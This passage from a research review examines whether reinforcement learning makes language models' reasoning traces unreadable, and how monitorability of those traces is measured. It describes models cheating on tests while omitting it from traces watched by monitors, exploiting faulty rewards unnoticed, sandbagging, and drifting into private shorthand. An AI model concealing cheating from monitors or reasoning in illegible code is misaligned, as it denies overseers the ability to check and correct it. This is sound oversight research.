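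Outcome-based training neither rewards nor penalizes readability, whereas Roger rewarded the model for being unreadable. His failure to get useful unreadable reasoning is therefore stronger evidence for this view. However, his reward also favored plain nonsense, and a model that has settled into nonsense produces few good attempts to learn from, a problem that ordinary training doesn't have.

Roger says to take the result with "a big grain of salt". The model was weak, the training was small by industry standards, and he did not search thoroughly for the best training settings. He reports scores only on the training problems, not on a separate test. He thinks a better starting point, better incentives or much more computing might have produced unreadable reasoning that worked. The model's size seems the most serious limit, because a larger model has learned many more kinds of shorthand and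 could find a useful one much sooner.

### How far training moves a model

Evidence from ordinary training, where nobody rewards strange wording, suggests that reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's word choices alone. The most detailed study, *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning. One version used DAPO, a recipe that has no divergence penalty and encourages exploration, and the other used SimpleRL, which is more restrictive. At every token in the solutions that each trained model had written to AIME 2024 problems, the researchers compared the probabilities that the trained and original models gave to possible next tokens.

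| | DAPO | SimpleRL |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with almost no change | over 83% | over 98% |
| Changed positions where the new favourite was already in the original's top three | over 80% | over 90% |
| Changed positions where the original gave the new favourite less than a 1% chance | about 5% | almost none |

These few changes were enough to produce the trained models' gains in accuracy. Meng and colleagues had the original model write solutions but substituted the DAPO model's choice of token wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly. Replacing 7.8% of the tokens raised accuracy from about 8% to over 44%, which matched the DAPO model. For SimpleRL, replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens, about 38 per solution, was enough to match the trained model. The trained models had mostly learned to choose better among continuations that were already plausible under the original model,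 as the exploration argument predicts.

Rare changes may still be important, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. At most 17% of positions changed noticeably under DAPO, and about 5% of the strongly changed ones promoted a very unlikely token. That is fewer than one token in a hundred overall, but a trace of 3,000 tokens could contain up to 25 of them, enough for a few private terms.

The comparison can also miss a large change in style, because at each position both models saw the trace the trained model had written so far. After 500 tokens of clipped shorthand, the original model will tend to continue in clipped shorthand too, so the two can agree almost everywhere even if the original would hardly ever write such a trace on its own. The style with a 4.5% chance of lapsing into English at each token would look almost unchanged on this measure.

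Theory also gives a reason to expect small movements, even without a penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that, under simplifying assumptions and with a reward of 0 or 1, training converges on the fully successful policy that diverges least from the starting model. If the model is flexible enough, that policy is the starting model with its failures removed. Suppose English gives the right answer half the time and the unlikely style always does. Removing the failures only doubles the style's share, from $10^{-20}$ to $2\times10^{-20}$. This result implies far more protection for English than the table above does, because the model can reach full reward by keeping its successful English traces and dropping the rest.

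A real model often can't predict which of its traces will succeed, and the theorem doesn't cover rewards with a length penalty, because shorter correct traces then score higher. In experiments without a divergence penalty, Shenfeld and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter model kept its older skills almost intact while learning new tasks through reinforcement learning. They note that nobody knows whether this holds for the largest models.

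In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared the problems models could solve before and after outcome-based reinforcement learning, often allowing thousands of attempts at each. In six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, newly solved problems made up at most 2% of those the trained model could solve. One model solved 48 new problems after training but no longer solved 175 that it had solved before. These results fit the idea that training mostly reinforces what a model can already do, but a model could still come to express the same solutions in unfamiliar language.

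### Getting there in small steps

Training can reach an unlikely style gradually. A model that would almost never write 1,000 tokens of shorthand may well write ten. If the traces containing those ten earn high reward, the updated model will write shorthand more often and for longer, and the next update starts from there. Each step is likely under the current model, even though the final style was unlikely under the original one. One forum participant sketches such a path, from switching languages between sentences, to dense multilingual puns, to words built from pieces of several languages.

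The theory allows for this. Foster and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, exploring step by step depends on the coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses. For the 1,000-token style, the odds are $10^{20}$ to one against the whole trace, but about 21 to one in favour of each next token.

Roger replies that, as described earlier, a new usage has to work before the model has practiced reading it. The only changes that avoid this problem take almost no extra effort to decode, such as dropping small words or switching languages, and other models can decode those too. He concedes that a model could slowly get better at interpreting loose wording and then move on to stranger forms, but he guesses that this would take longer than the first reinforcement-learning run of $10^{28}$ arithmetic operations.

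Another participant in the dispute estimated that $10^{27}$ operations of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a new language, assuming that reinforcement learning teaches 100 times less per operation than pretraining and that only a tenth of it goes into new ways of thinking. Roger puts the first ratio at 10,000, which would raise the estimate to $10^{29}$. He reasons that DeepSeek-V3, R1-Zero's base model, would be hard to compress below 10 gigabytes, while about a megabyte of transcripts could pass on what reinforcement learning added. The other participant doubted that the size of the transcripts was the right measure. Roger also expects developers to scale up mainly by running more attempts in parallel, which adds few of the successive updates that a gradual change of language would need.

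Experiments on other skills suggest that a model can learn a great deal through small steps if each step is rewarded. Clay and colleagues also gave partial credit for text that came close to the film line, and found that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward of this kind can teach a model behaviour that it almost never showed at the start. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes training a model on programming problems that it had failed at every attempt. The researchers first rewarded the model for each test its program passed. It began to learn during this phase, although fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test. When the researchers then rewarded only complete solutions, the model suddenly found the key strategy and learned to solve nearly all the problems.

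The small-steps objection therefore refutes any claim that a model can never reach a style it would not have sampled at the start. Roger's reply still holds for an elaborate new code, because a reward for right answers gives no credit for a partly developed one. The reply is much weaker for gradual compression under a length penalty, where each token saved raises the reward immediately. It also does not rule out random drift, which needs no reward.

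*Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs*, a one-week project, tested two rewards on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the reward favoured reasoning in emojis, the model repeated the emojis from its example prompt and developed no useful language. When the reward favoured short traces, the model quickly began to shorten people's names to single letters, but a reader could still tell who was who.

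## The view that it depends on the reward and the starting model

Some researchers think that whether traces stay readable depends on particulars, such as the size of a length penalty or how often the starting model already writes shorthand, and that outcome-based training has no general tendency to make them unreadable. A group at Google DeepMind focuses mainly on the reward, while the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist places more emphasis on the starting model.

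### Rewards that conflict

In a 2026 paper, Max Kaufmann, David Lindner, Roland Zimmermann and Rohin Shah split the total reward into a part that sees only the output and a part that sees only the trace:

$$R(y,z)=R_{\text{out}}(y)+R_{\text{trace}}(z).$$

Pure outcome-based training uses only the output reward. A length penalty or a penalty from a monitor that reads the trace is part of the trace reward. The trace reward favours particular words, while the output reward favours whatever computation leads to a good output. Kaufmann and colleagues expect trouble when the favoured words can't describe that computation.

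They call two rewards in conflict if no trace that scores well on $R_{\text{trace}}$ can describe the computation needed to score well on $R_{\text{out}}$. For example, cheating may be the best way to pass a programming task's tests, while a monitor penalises any mention of cheating in the trace. Two rewards are orthogonal if at least one trace can satisfy both. A reward for writing in capitals is orthogonal to the reward for passing the tests, because the model can still write in capitals that it is about to cheat. Two rewards are aligned if any trace that scores well on $R_{\text{trace}}$ makes the model do computations that improve its output, as when a grader rewards sound steps and penalises flawed ones.

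A hypothetical example shows why the capitals do no harm. Suppose cheating always passes the tests and honest code passes 40% of the time. The monitor deducts 1 point for a mention of cheating, and capitals earn a bonus of 0.5 points.

| What the model does | Tests only | Tests and monitor | Tests and capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and says so in the trace | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Cheats and keeps quiet | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
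| Writes honest code | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Under the monitor, a model that cheats scores a full point more if its reasoning doesn't mention the cheating. With the capitals bonus or the tests alone, it scores the same either way, as the first two rows of the table show. Kaufmann and colleagues expect the model to keep saying what it is doing because it started out that way. They assume the traces are transparent at the start, on the grounds that current models reason in human language and tend to write down all the critical steps of a hard problem.

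A reward can change category when the task changes. If the model couldn't cheat on these tests, it could avoid the monitor's penalty without losing any output reward, so the penalty would be orthogonal. To classify a reward before training, a developer therefore has to know which behaviours the output reward favours, including any unintended cheats.

### Keeping track of a coin

Kaufmann and colleagues tested their scheme on a task in which a language model follows a sequence of coin flips and works out the coin's final state. They paired the output reward with different trace rewards and checked whether a monitor could still recognise coin-related reasoning in the trace. They used their definitions to predict which pairs should cause trouble. Their experiments included both ordinary reinforcement learning and an in-context version, where the model learns from feedback in its prompt and its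 weights stay fixed.

The length penalty was a conflicting reward here. The model has to keep updating the coin's state to get the answer right, but it has to do so in very few tokens to avoid the penalty. It started using abbreviations that made it ambiguous what it was reasoning about. For example, suppose a trace begins "The coin starts heads up. The first person turns it over, so now it's tails. The second leaves it alone." If this is shortened to "H T T", the model can still track the coin's state because it also has the question. But someone reading only the trace can't tell that the letters stand for a coin rather than something else with two states.

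Monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards and stayed high under orthogonal and aligned ones, as expected from the classification. The abbreviated trace in the example isn't deceptive, though, because it records every step, and adding the word "coin" would make it clear again. With a milder penalty, the model might keep that word, and the same kind of reward could then count as orthogonal. But by the earlier inequality for compression, even a small penalty favours dropping a word that doesn't help the model reach the answer.

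Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimise. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to the models' strong tendency to reason transparently, and think it helps explain why models in some earlier experiments didn't learn to hide their reasoning even when the reward favoured it. Roger's failure to get useful unreadable mathematics from a small model in *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* looks like an example. OpenAI found that reasoning models struggle to control their reasoning traces even when told that a monitor is reading them, and that further post-training makes them worse at it. But larger models had more control, so this obstacle may shrink as models grow.

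### When nothing rewards the trace

With no trace reward, every trace scores equally well on $R_{\text{trace}}$. The framework's definitions therefore classify pure outcome-based training as orthogonal, and the framework predicts that traces will stay transparent. This prediction leaves out semantic drift. Traces can drift in a random walk when different traces earn the same reward, and the "tests only" column contains such a tie.

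Experiments without a trace reward have also found a failure more abrupt than drift. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models with rewards that scored only the output. For each of three tasks, they trained one copy on a reward that matched the instructions and another on one that contradicted them.

| Instruction | What the faulty reward favoured | How often the trained models did it |
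|---|---|---|
| Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% |
| Score two answers that people liked equally | Preferring Google's Gemini to Anthropic's Claude | 93–100% |
| Write code that solves a problem | Passing some of the tests but not all | 59–67% |

A monitor that read the traces flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the faulty reward. On the first task, a model could reason about staying within the word limit and then write three times that many words. Most of these traces were readable. In them, the model kept discussing the instructions while training changed what it did afterwards, even though no reward favoured concealment.

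Kaufmann and colleagues could reply that their framework is mainly about tasks where the model needs the trace, and that writing too much takes no planning, but an experiment by Yan and Hewitt weakens this reply. They inserted traces from trained models into the original, untrained model. On the word-limit task, the original model exceeded the limit about as often when given traces that merely listed many topics to cover as when given traces that openly stated the aim of exceeding it. The overrun was therefore partly due to the list, which a monitor could easily mistake for ordinary planning.

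Their coding runs count against the view that the reward and the starting model determine the outcome. Yan and Hewitt repeated each run with three random seeds, keeping the reward and the starting model the same. In some runs of OpenAI's two open models, the traces stayed long and included a draft of the code, which let the monitor spot the fault. In others, the traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

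A reward on the output can also affect the trace, because the same network writes both. Yan and Hewitt cite a 2025 paper by Drori and colleagues, which found that supervising the output can teach a model to obscure its trace.

### A good start

nostalgebraist doubts that hard problems put much constraint on how a model words its reasoning, at least at current levels of ability. If many styles work about equally well, the style a model ends up with will depend on messy details of its training and on how it wrote at the outset. On this hypothesis, a model whose traces are already clear when reinforcement learning begins is likely to stay on a readable course. 1a3orn broadly agrees, and adds that mid-training probably matters too.

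The random walk between "so" and "therefore" suggests how this might work. The random steps in the model's preference are proportional to

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the probability of "therefore". They are largest when the model uses each word half the time. If it starts out writing "therefore" 99.9% of the time, it hardly ever tries the alternative, and the steps are about 16 times smaller. The 10,000 updates that typically moved an undecided model by 1 logit would move this one by about 0.06. Firm habits should last, then, but unreadable habits would last just as well as readable ones.

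nostalgebraist's main evidence is that o3 looks like an exception. In a sample that OpenAI published from the study of its traces, the model worries that "they can inspect vantage of conversation". nostalgebraist has read traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and several other families, and found nothing as strange. Some of those models are more capable than o3, and some probably had much more reinforcement learning. If heavy outcome-based training were enough to produce o3's style, one would expect another developer to have stumbled into it by now.

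*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, by a researcher who posts as Jozdien, compared 14 models and reported that R1, R1-Zero and Qwen's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave perfectly coherent answers. nostalgebraist suspected that the company hosting R1 for the experiment had set it up badly, and reran Jozdien's code with a different host in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026). The test used 100 hard science questions with three attempts at each. GPT-4o scored the reasoning traces, giving higher scores to text that was harder to read.

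| R1's results | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from the new host scored above 5. The model on the original host also did worse at the task, especially on the questions where its traces had been hardest to read, so the most likely explanation is a fault in the setup. Jozdien found this "pretty convincing" and accepted that the paper's evidence didn't support some of its claims.

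This removes R1 as a second example of o3's problem, but it is weaker evidence about outcome-based training alone, because R1 was also trained on worked examples and with a language reward. R1-Zero was trained with neither, and the evidence that it mixed languages comes from DeepSeek itself, so it doesn't depend on an outside host.

### Changing the starting point

Comparisons between companies' models can't isolate the effect of the starting model, because the companies also use different data, rewards and methods. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, varied the starting model directly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the answers. They then deleted any statement of the answer from each reasoning trace and asked a second model to work out the answer, once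 from the trace alone and once from the trace and the question together. They counted the trace as sufficient if the two guesses agreed.

Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. Tasks with high sufficiency before training tended to have high sufficiency afterwards (rank correlation 0.62). Yu and colleagues then took eight tasks on which the traces had ended up nearly useless to the second model. They fine-tuned the original model on a few traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, which they had prompted to explain the steps as if to a student, before applying reinforcement learning.

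| Worked traces before reinforcement learning | Approximate sufficiency at the end |
|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.75 |

Two examples were enough to keep sufficiency from collapsing, and sufficiency then rose during training that rewarded only answers. Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without the examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples. This is the best evidence for the good-initialisation hypothesis, but it comes from a small model and short runs, and a trace can be sufficient without being in ordinary language.

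Some traces may have stayed informative because the model needed them, whatever its initial habits, and this could also explain the correlation across tasks. On tasks where traces ended up both insufficient and unimportant to the model's answer, a model trained to answer directly did about as well as one trained to reason. On the other tasks, reasoning raised accuracy by 18 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues also got clearer traces without worked examples, by adding sufficiency to the reward, and accuracy stayed about the same. Kaufmann's definition of an aligned reward requires better outputs, so this reward seems to be orthogonal, yet it improved the traces rather than just leaving them unharmed. Anwar and colleagues had similar success with an objective that strengthens the statistical link between trace and output. It restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three models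 with deliberately degraded traces. The three categories are more useful for predicting harm than for identifying which rewards will help.

### Does "good initialisation" predict anything?

The commenter on o3 complains that nostalgebraist's side explains each unreadable model only after the fact, by some fault specific to its training. Their example is GPT-5.3-Codex, which wrote 0.55% of its reasoning tokens in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. nostalgebraist replied that they would have expected new oddities in OpenAI's models and none in Anthropic's, but conceded that they were saying this in hindsight.

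nostalgebraist has a similar complaint about the other side. If unreadable traces count as evidence for drift, and readable ones only show that a developer must have intervened, no model's traces could count against it. Recent Claude models are the main case in dispute. By nostalgebraist's account, Anthropic stopped deliberately rewarding traces from Claude 4.5 onwards but still fine-tuned new models on older models' traces, and the new models stayed readable. That fits a good start, unless Anthropic was still supervising the traces by accident, as the commenter suspects.

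The hypothesis is circular if "good" just means that the traces turned out well. Fine-tuning on traces isn't automatically good either. OpenAI fine-tuned o3 on traces during late-stage safety training, and this seems to have made the model's repetitive loops more common, which surprised both sides. nostalgebraist has made one forecast, that Claude will never become as hard to read as o3. That outcome wouldn't show which of the two explanations is right, because continued supervision at Anthropic would have the same result.

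Yu's correlation is more promising because the researchers measured the starting traces before training. The random-walk calculation would allow an even finer prediction. Wording should be most likely to drift where the starting model already gives similar probabilities to several alternatives, which a developer can measure before reinforcement learning begins.

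## How the readability of reasoning is measured

People who expect reasoning traces to become less readable often cite counts of strange words in OpenAI's traces. Those who doubt this point to how ordinary other companies' traces look, or to the high marks a grading model gives them. OpenAI mostly reports how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so the choice of measure explains part of the disagreement.

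The most direct approach would compare a model's writing with human writing. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $P_{\text{human}}$ gives the probability that people would write each trace and answer for question $x$. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over what people would write, of the logarithm of the human probability divided by the model's. Nobody can compute $P_{\text{human}}$, so Sullivan and Koller treat it as a fixed unknown in their proofs.

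Even if someone could compute this number, it wouldn't measure readability. It grows when a model stops writing what people would write, whatever it writes instead. A model that writes like a person half the time and produces gibberish the other half is still at least half as likely as a person to write any given trace, so its drift can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that almost always opens with the same clear English sentence can have a much higher drift, because it rarely uses the other openings that people use.

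The definition of language drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning trace. Sullivan and Koller prove that any cap on drift limits the reward a model can reach, and they take this to suggest that developers can't keep the traces of frontier models monitorable without losing performance. But the proof works by making the model ever more certain of the right answer. They acknowledge that the traces need not change at all, though they still count the result as language drift.

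### Surface measures

A practical substitute is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, such as a base model that has had only pretraining. For a trace of $N$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(z)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P(z_t\mid x,z_{<t})\Big).$$

If the base model gives three tokens in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

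Dropped words, odd vocabulary and broken grammar all tend to raise perplexity. But perplexity is an average over all the tokens in a trace, so a few private terms barely change it. If 990 tokens each have a probability of 1/3 and ten strange ones each have a probability of one in a million, the perplexity is 3.4. It would be 3 if the ten strange tokens had been ordinary, and a change of topic could easily make the same difference. A meaningless loop can have a lower perplexity than good prose, because after a trace has repeated a phrase several times, the next repetition is easy to predict.

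What the formula measures also depends on the text it is applied to. *OPERA* (2026), which describes a training method for open-ended tasks, applies it to a reference answer and rewards reasoning that makes that answer more probable under the model. A low value here indicates that the reasoning helps the model predict the answer, but it isn't evidence that a person can read the reasoning.

The share of tokens in non-Latin scripts is easier to compute. GPT-5.3-Codex stood out on this measure, with 0.55% against 0.016% for GPT-5. A commenter under *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes Apollo's finding that the foreign words often made sense in their English sentences and were more common when the model was stuck in a loop. In a trace of 3,000 tokens, 0.55% is 16 or 17 tokens, but the average doesn't show whether most traces contain a few foreign words or one trace in 200 is almost entirely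 in Chinese. The measure also misses o3's "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which contains no non-Latin characters.

Comparing word frequencies in reasoning traces with those in web text catches odd vocabulary. 1a3orn had suspected that the published odd passages were picked as extreme cases, perhaps one trace in a thousand. Another participant replied that "overshadow" appears up to 60,000 times as often in some of o3's traces as in web text. 1a3orn conceded that the odd words are very common, but still thought that the published passages were selected.

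A ratio like this can be large just because a word is rare on the web. If a word makes up one in ten million words of web text, using it once in 10,000 words makes it a thousand times as common. Subject matter also raises the ratio, since "hypotenuse" is bound to be more common in geometry problems than on the web. "Redwood" appears up to 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens in some of OpenAI's alignment tests. It could be a private term or a reference to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and someone has to read the passages to find out which.

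Compression should also reduce the density of small verbs such as "is". For example, "The first product is 340 and the second is 68" has two such verbs in ten words, while "340, 68" has none. But switching from sentences to equations will lower the density too. Semantic drift may leave the density unchanged, because a sentence like "the vantage is illusions" has a normal share of verbs.

### Ratings

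A rater can judge whether the text makes sense, which word counts don't measure. Some researchers have asked people to rate reasoning traces, but these can run to thousands of words, so others use a language model instead.

Emmons and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade reasoning traces for legibility and coverage, each from 0 to 4. The grading instructions include sample traces for finding the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. The trace "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but only 2 for coverage, because it doesn't explain where the 25 comes from. A trace that describes clouds shaped like the numbers gets 2 on both scales.

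To check the grader, researchers damaged good traces by encoding them, rewriting them in a fictional language, or imitating the odd style that Schoen and others had found. Legibility scores fell from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0 and 50%. The grader can therefore detect severe damage, but it might miss slow drift, in which every sentence looks like English but a few words have changed meaning.

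On hard problems, the five models tested scored between 97.3% and 99.9% for legibility. Scores this close to 100% make the models hard to compare, and changing the grader can affect a score as much as changing the model. Qwen3 235B scored 97.3% when graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 93.6% when graded by the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2%, although Jozdien's study had found it one of the least readable models. The faulty host probably explains much of the difference, but the choice of traces may explain some of it. Emmons and colleagues graded only traces that led to right answers, while Jozdien also included traces that led to wrong ones. Emmons and colleagues wanted to measure readability separately from ability, since a model's reasoning can become confused on a hard problem. That is reasonable, but it excludes many of the traces most likely to be unreadable.

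A grader may also find a trace easier to follow than a person would. It was instructed to judge whether an unaided human could follow the trace, but Emmons and colleagues note that the grader's own ability affects which missing steps it accepts. They also advise developers not to train on the scores, since a model could learn to score higher without becoming any clearer.

### Giving the trace to a weaker model

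Another approach is to give a reader the trace and see what the reader can do with it. For *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models. The problems came from competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA) and law school admission test logic puzzles (LSAT).

For each trace that had led to a right answer, a weaker model received the first three sentences, then the first six, and so on up to the whole trace. Each time, it had to continue from there and answer the question. The main weaker models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about one billion, neither of which is a reasoning model.

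The main score, called first-order transfer utility, is the reader's average accuracy along the whole length of the trace. If a trace has 12 sentences, and the reader fails after three and six but succeeds after nine and twelve, the score is 50%. A trace that opened by giving away the answer could score 100% without showing any reasoning, so there is also a second-order score:

$$\frac{-\sum_{x}h(x)\log h(x)}{\log |X|}$$

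Here $h(x)$ is the share of traces on which the reader first succeeds at point $x$, and $|X|$ is the number of points. The measure is 0 if the reader always first succeeds at the same point and 1 if first success is equally likely at every point.

Six of the models show the main pattern on the mathematics problems:

| Model | Its own accuracy | Tokens per trace | Weaker readers' average accuracy |
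|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 581 | 34.7% |
| Magistral Small | 85% | 684 | 34.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 593 | 39.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 93% | 2,164 | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 3,456 | 54.9% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron 32B | 81% | 4,471 | 57.7% |

Concise traces left out steps that a strong model can fill in but a weak one can't. Across all three problem sets, transfer utility correlated at 0.68 with trace length and at −0.35 with the accuracy of the model that wrote the trace. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate and the most efficient models write the least useful traces. The evidence on accuracy is weak, since Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in transfer utility.

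Trace length alone could explain some of this pattern. A reader given the first tenth of a trace sees about 447 tokens if the full trace has 4,471, but only 58 if it has 581. After Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length, the new ranking of models still had a correlation of 0.73 with the old one. Traces that reached the answer earlier also helped readers slightly more, so the score partly reflects how early a trace gives the answer away.

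The same research tested whether useful traces are easier to check. Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted errors into correct traces, and Phi-3-Mini flagged traces that appeared to contain a mistake. In mathematics, its flags were more often correct for models with higher transfer utility (rank correlation 0.90). Among traces that were wrong without inserted errors, it caught 73% of Kimi K2's and 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. But on the science questions, no relationship remained after the adjustment for length. When Llama-3.2-1B checked the mathematics traces with inserted errors, its overall performance was worse for models with higher transfer utility (−0.61).

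The test doesn't separate strange wording from missing steps. GPT-OSS-120B's traces were among the least useful to weaker models, yet Gemini scored them 99.7% for legibility in Emmons's study. Both results could be right if the traces are clearly worded but leave out a lot. Roytburg and colleagues caution that what suits a weak model may differ from what suits a person.

### OpenAI's monitorability score

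OpenAI gives a monitor a specific question about a model's behaviour, such as whether a hint changed its answer. The true-positive rate is the share of cases with the behaviour in which the monitor says yes. The true-negative rate is the share of cases without it in which the monitor says no. The score, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses, multiplies the two:

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}.$$

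A monitor that classifies 99% of positive cases and 99% of negative cases correctly scores 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. One that flags every case catches all the positives but gets every negative wrong, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. Guessing by coin flip scores 0.25. Plain accuracy would be misleading because if only one trace in 100 involves cheating, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time.

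A monitor with a high score can still raise many false alarms. If ten of 1,000 traces contain cheating, the monitor that scores 0.98 will catch about ten and wrongly flag about ten of the 990 honest ones, so about half of its alarms will be false.

OpenAI uses three kinds of evaluation. In an intervention evaluation, researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint towards a wrong answer, and the monitor must detect the effect. In a process evaluation, the monitor must identify the method the model used to solve a problem. Someone has to label those methods first, which limits the size of the test. *OwlSight* (2026), which reuses some of OpenAI's material, has such labels for 68 traces on AIME problems and 29 on GPQA questions. In an outcome-property evaluation, the monitor must predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on an impossible programming task.

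Intervention evaluations are vulnerable to noise. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes sampling each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. If a model gives the target answer 30% of the time in both conditions, the measured difference has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Chance alone will make many ineffective interventions look effective, and the evaluation will then penalize the monitor for missing an influence that didn't exist.

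This produced a false alarm in OpenAI's research. Monitorability seemed to fall late in a large training run, on a test for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), because the intervention had mostly stopped working and many of the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the samples to decide whether an intervention had a real effect, and the rest to compute the score. They don't report a result if fewer than 10% of the problems qualify, which excludes the late part of that run.

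Some researchers argue that a monitor's score captures unreadable wording indirectly. A monitor can succeed only if the trace contains the relevant information and the monitor understands it, so wording it can't understand should lower the score. However, a low score doesn't show whether the information was missing or unreadable.

A trace that is hard to read can also score well, because the monitor only has to answer one question about it. If the monitor finds "key there 408. grab. no calc.", the rest of the trace could be incomprehensible without affecting the result. A monitor can also fill in gaps. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that leaves 2 × 2 = 4 out of a long multiplication, an omission that doesn't matter if the monitor can supply the step itself. The score may therefore stay high through the early stages of drift and fall only when the drift affects the words that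 the monitor needs.

### Causal importance and sufficiency

A trace can be easy to read and have no effect on the answer. To test for this, Yu and colleagues cut the trace off after each token and make the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability it gives to its eventual answer after $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ the probability after the whole trace. The causal importance of reasoning is

$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big).$$

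JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and about 0.69 when one is 0 and the other is 1 (using natural logarithms). Causal importance is about 0.35 if the model's probability for its eventual answer stays near 0 until halfway through the trace and is 1 from then on, and it is 0 if that probability is 1 from the start. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the term post-hoc rationalization for a plausible trace that a model builds backwards from an answer it has already chosen.

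This tests one aspect of faithfulness, so a trace in an unreadable private code would pass if the model relied on it. The test also gives a low score to a model that reaches the right answer early and spends the rest of the trace looking for mistakes, even if the same habit corrects its answers on other problems.

Yu's results on worked examples use a measure called sufficiency of reasoning, which tests what another reader can get from the trace. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the trace and give the trace to a second model, the verifier, both with and without the question. The trace scores 1 if the verifier gives the same answer in both cases and 0 if it doesn't.

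Yu and colleagues call this measure permissive because a trace can pass without containing every necessary step. Two identical wrong guesses also count as a pass. A trace could also pass by repeating the question and letting the verifier solve it, so they built a stricter version that also deletes paraphrases of the question. A low score is more informative, but a trace with a low score can still be clearly worded. For example, "Apply each operation in order, then read off the result" is clear English but would give the verifier nothing to work from.

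### What to hold fixed

Researchers testing whether training makes traces less readable have to compare versions of a model that also differ in ability. Suppose a grader gives a readability score of 4 to every trace on an easy problem and 3 to every trace on a hard one. A model first solves 80 easy problems and 20 hard ones, and after more training it solves 80 of each. The average score for correct answers falls from 3.8 to 3.5 because more of them are for hard problems, even though the traces on each kind of problem are as readable as before.

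Comparing only the problems that both versions solve would remove this effect. But a problem that once required written steps may become easy enough for the model to solve without them. Researchers would therefore also need to measure how much accuracy each version loses when it has to answer without writing out steps, and choose problems where that loss is large for both versions.

Comparisons need a similar control for trace length. OpenAI plots its monitorability score against length at several settings of reasoning effort, so readers can compare models at equal length. Wang and Reid's *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) makes a finer comparison by sampling a model repeatedly on one question and pairing a shorter trace with a longer one that follows the same plan. Matching both plan and length across stages of training would help separate a change in wording from a change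 in how much the model writes down. The unadjusted result also matters, because adjusting for length removes part of the effect of compression.

The same reader model should be used throughout, and it should come from a different family than the model whose reasoning it reads. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* uses Qwen models as both its main and alternative monitors, so their agreement can't rule out the influence of shared habits. Even closely related models can differ, though. Sullivan and Koller found that separate training runs with the same starting model and data developed distinct ways of writing. Adding a reader from the same family would help diagnose why traces become harder to follow. If only the outside reader got worse at following them, that would suggest a private vocabulary, while a decline in both would fit missing steps or text that no longer makes sense to any reader.

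## Telling unreadable reasoning from code, notation and other languages

A reasoning trace that switches from English to Chinese may be easy to follow for someone who reads both languages, even if it looks broken to someone who reads only English. People often cite R1-Zero's mixed-language traces as evidence that outcome-based training makes reasoning unreadable, but a translator could undo much of the mixing. A strange trace shouldn't count as evidence for or against any view until someone has checked whether anybody could read it.

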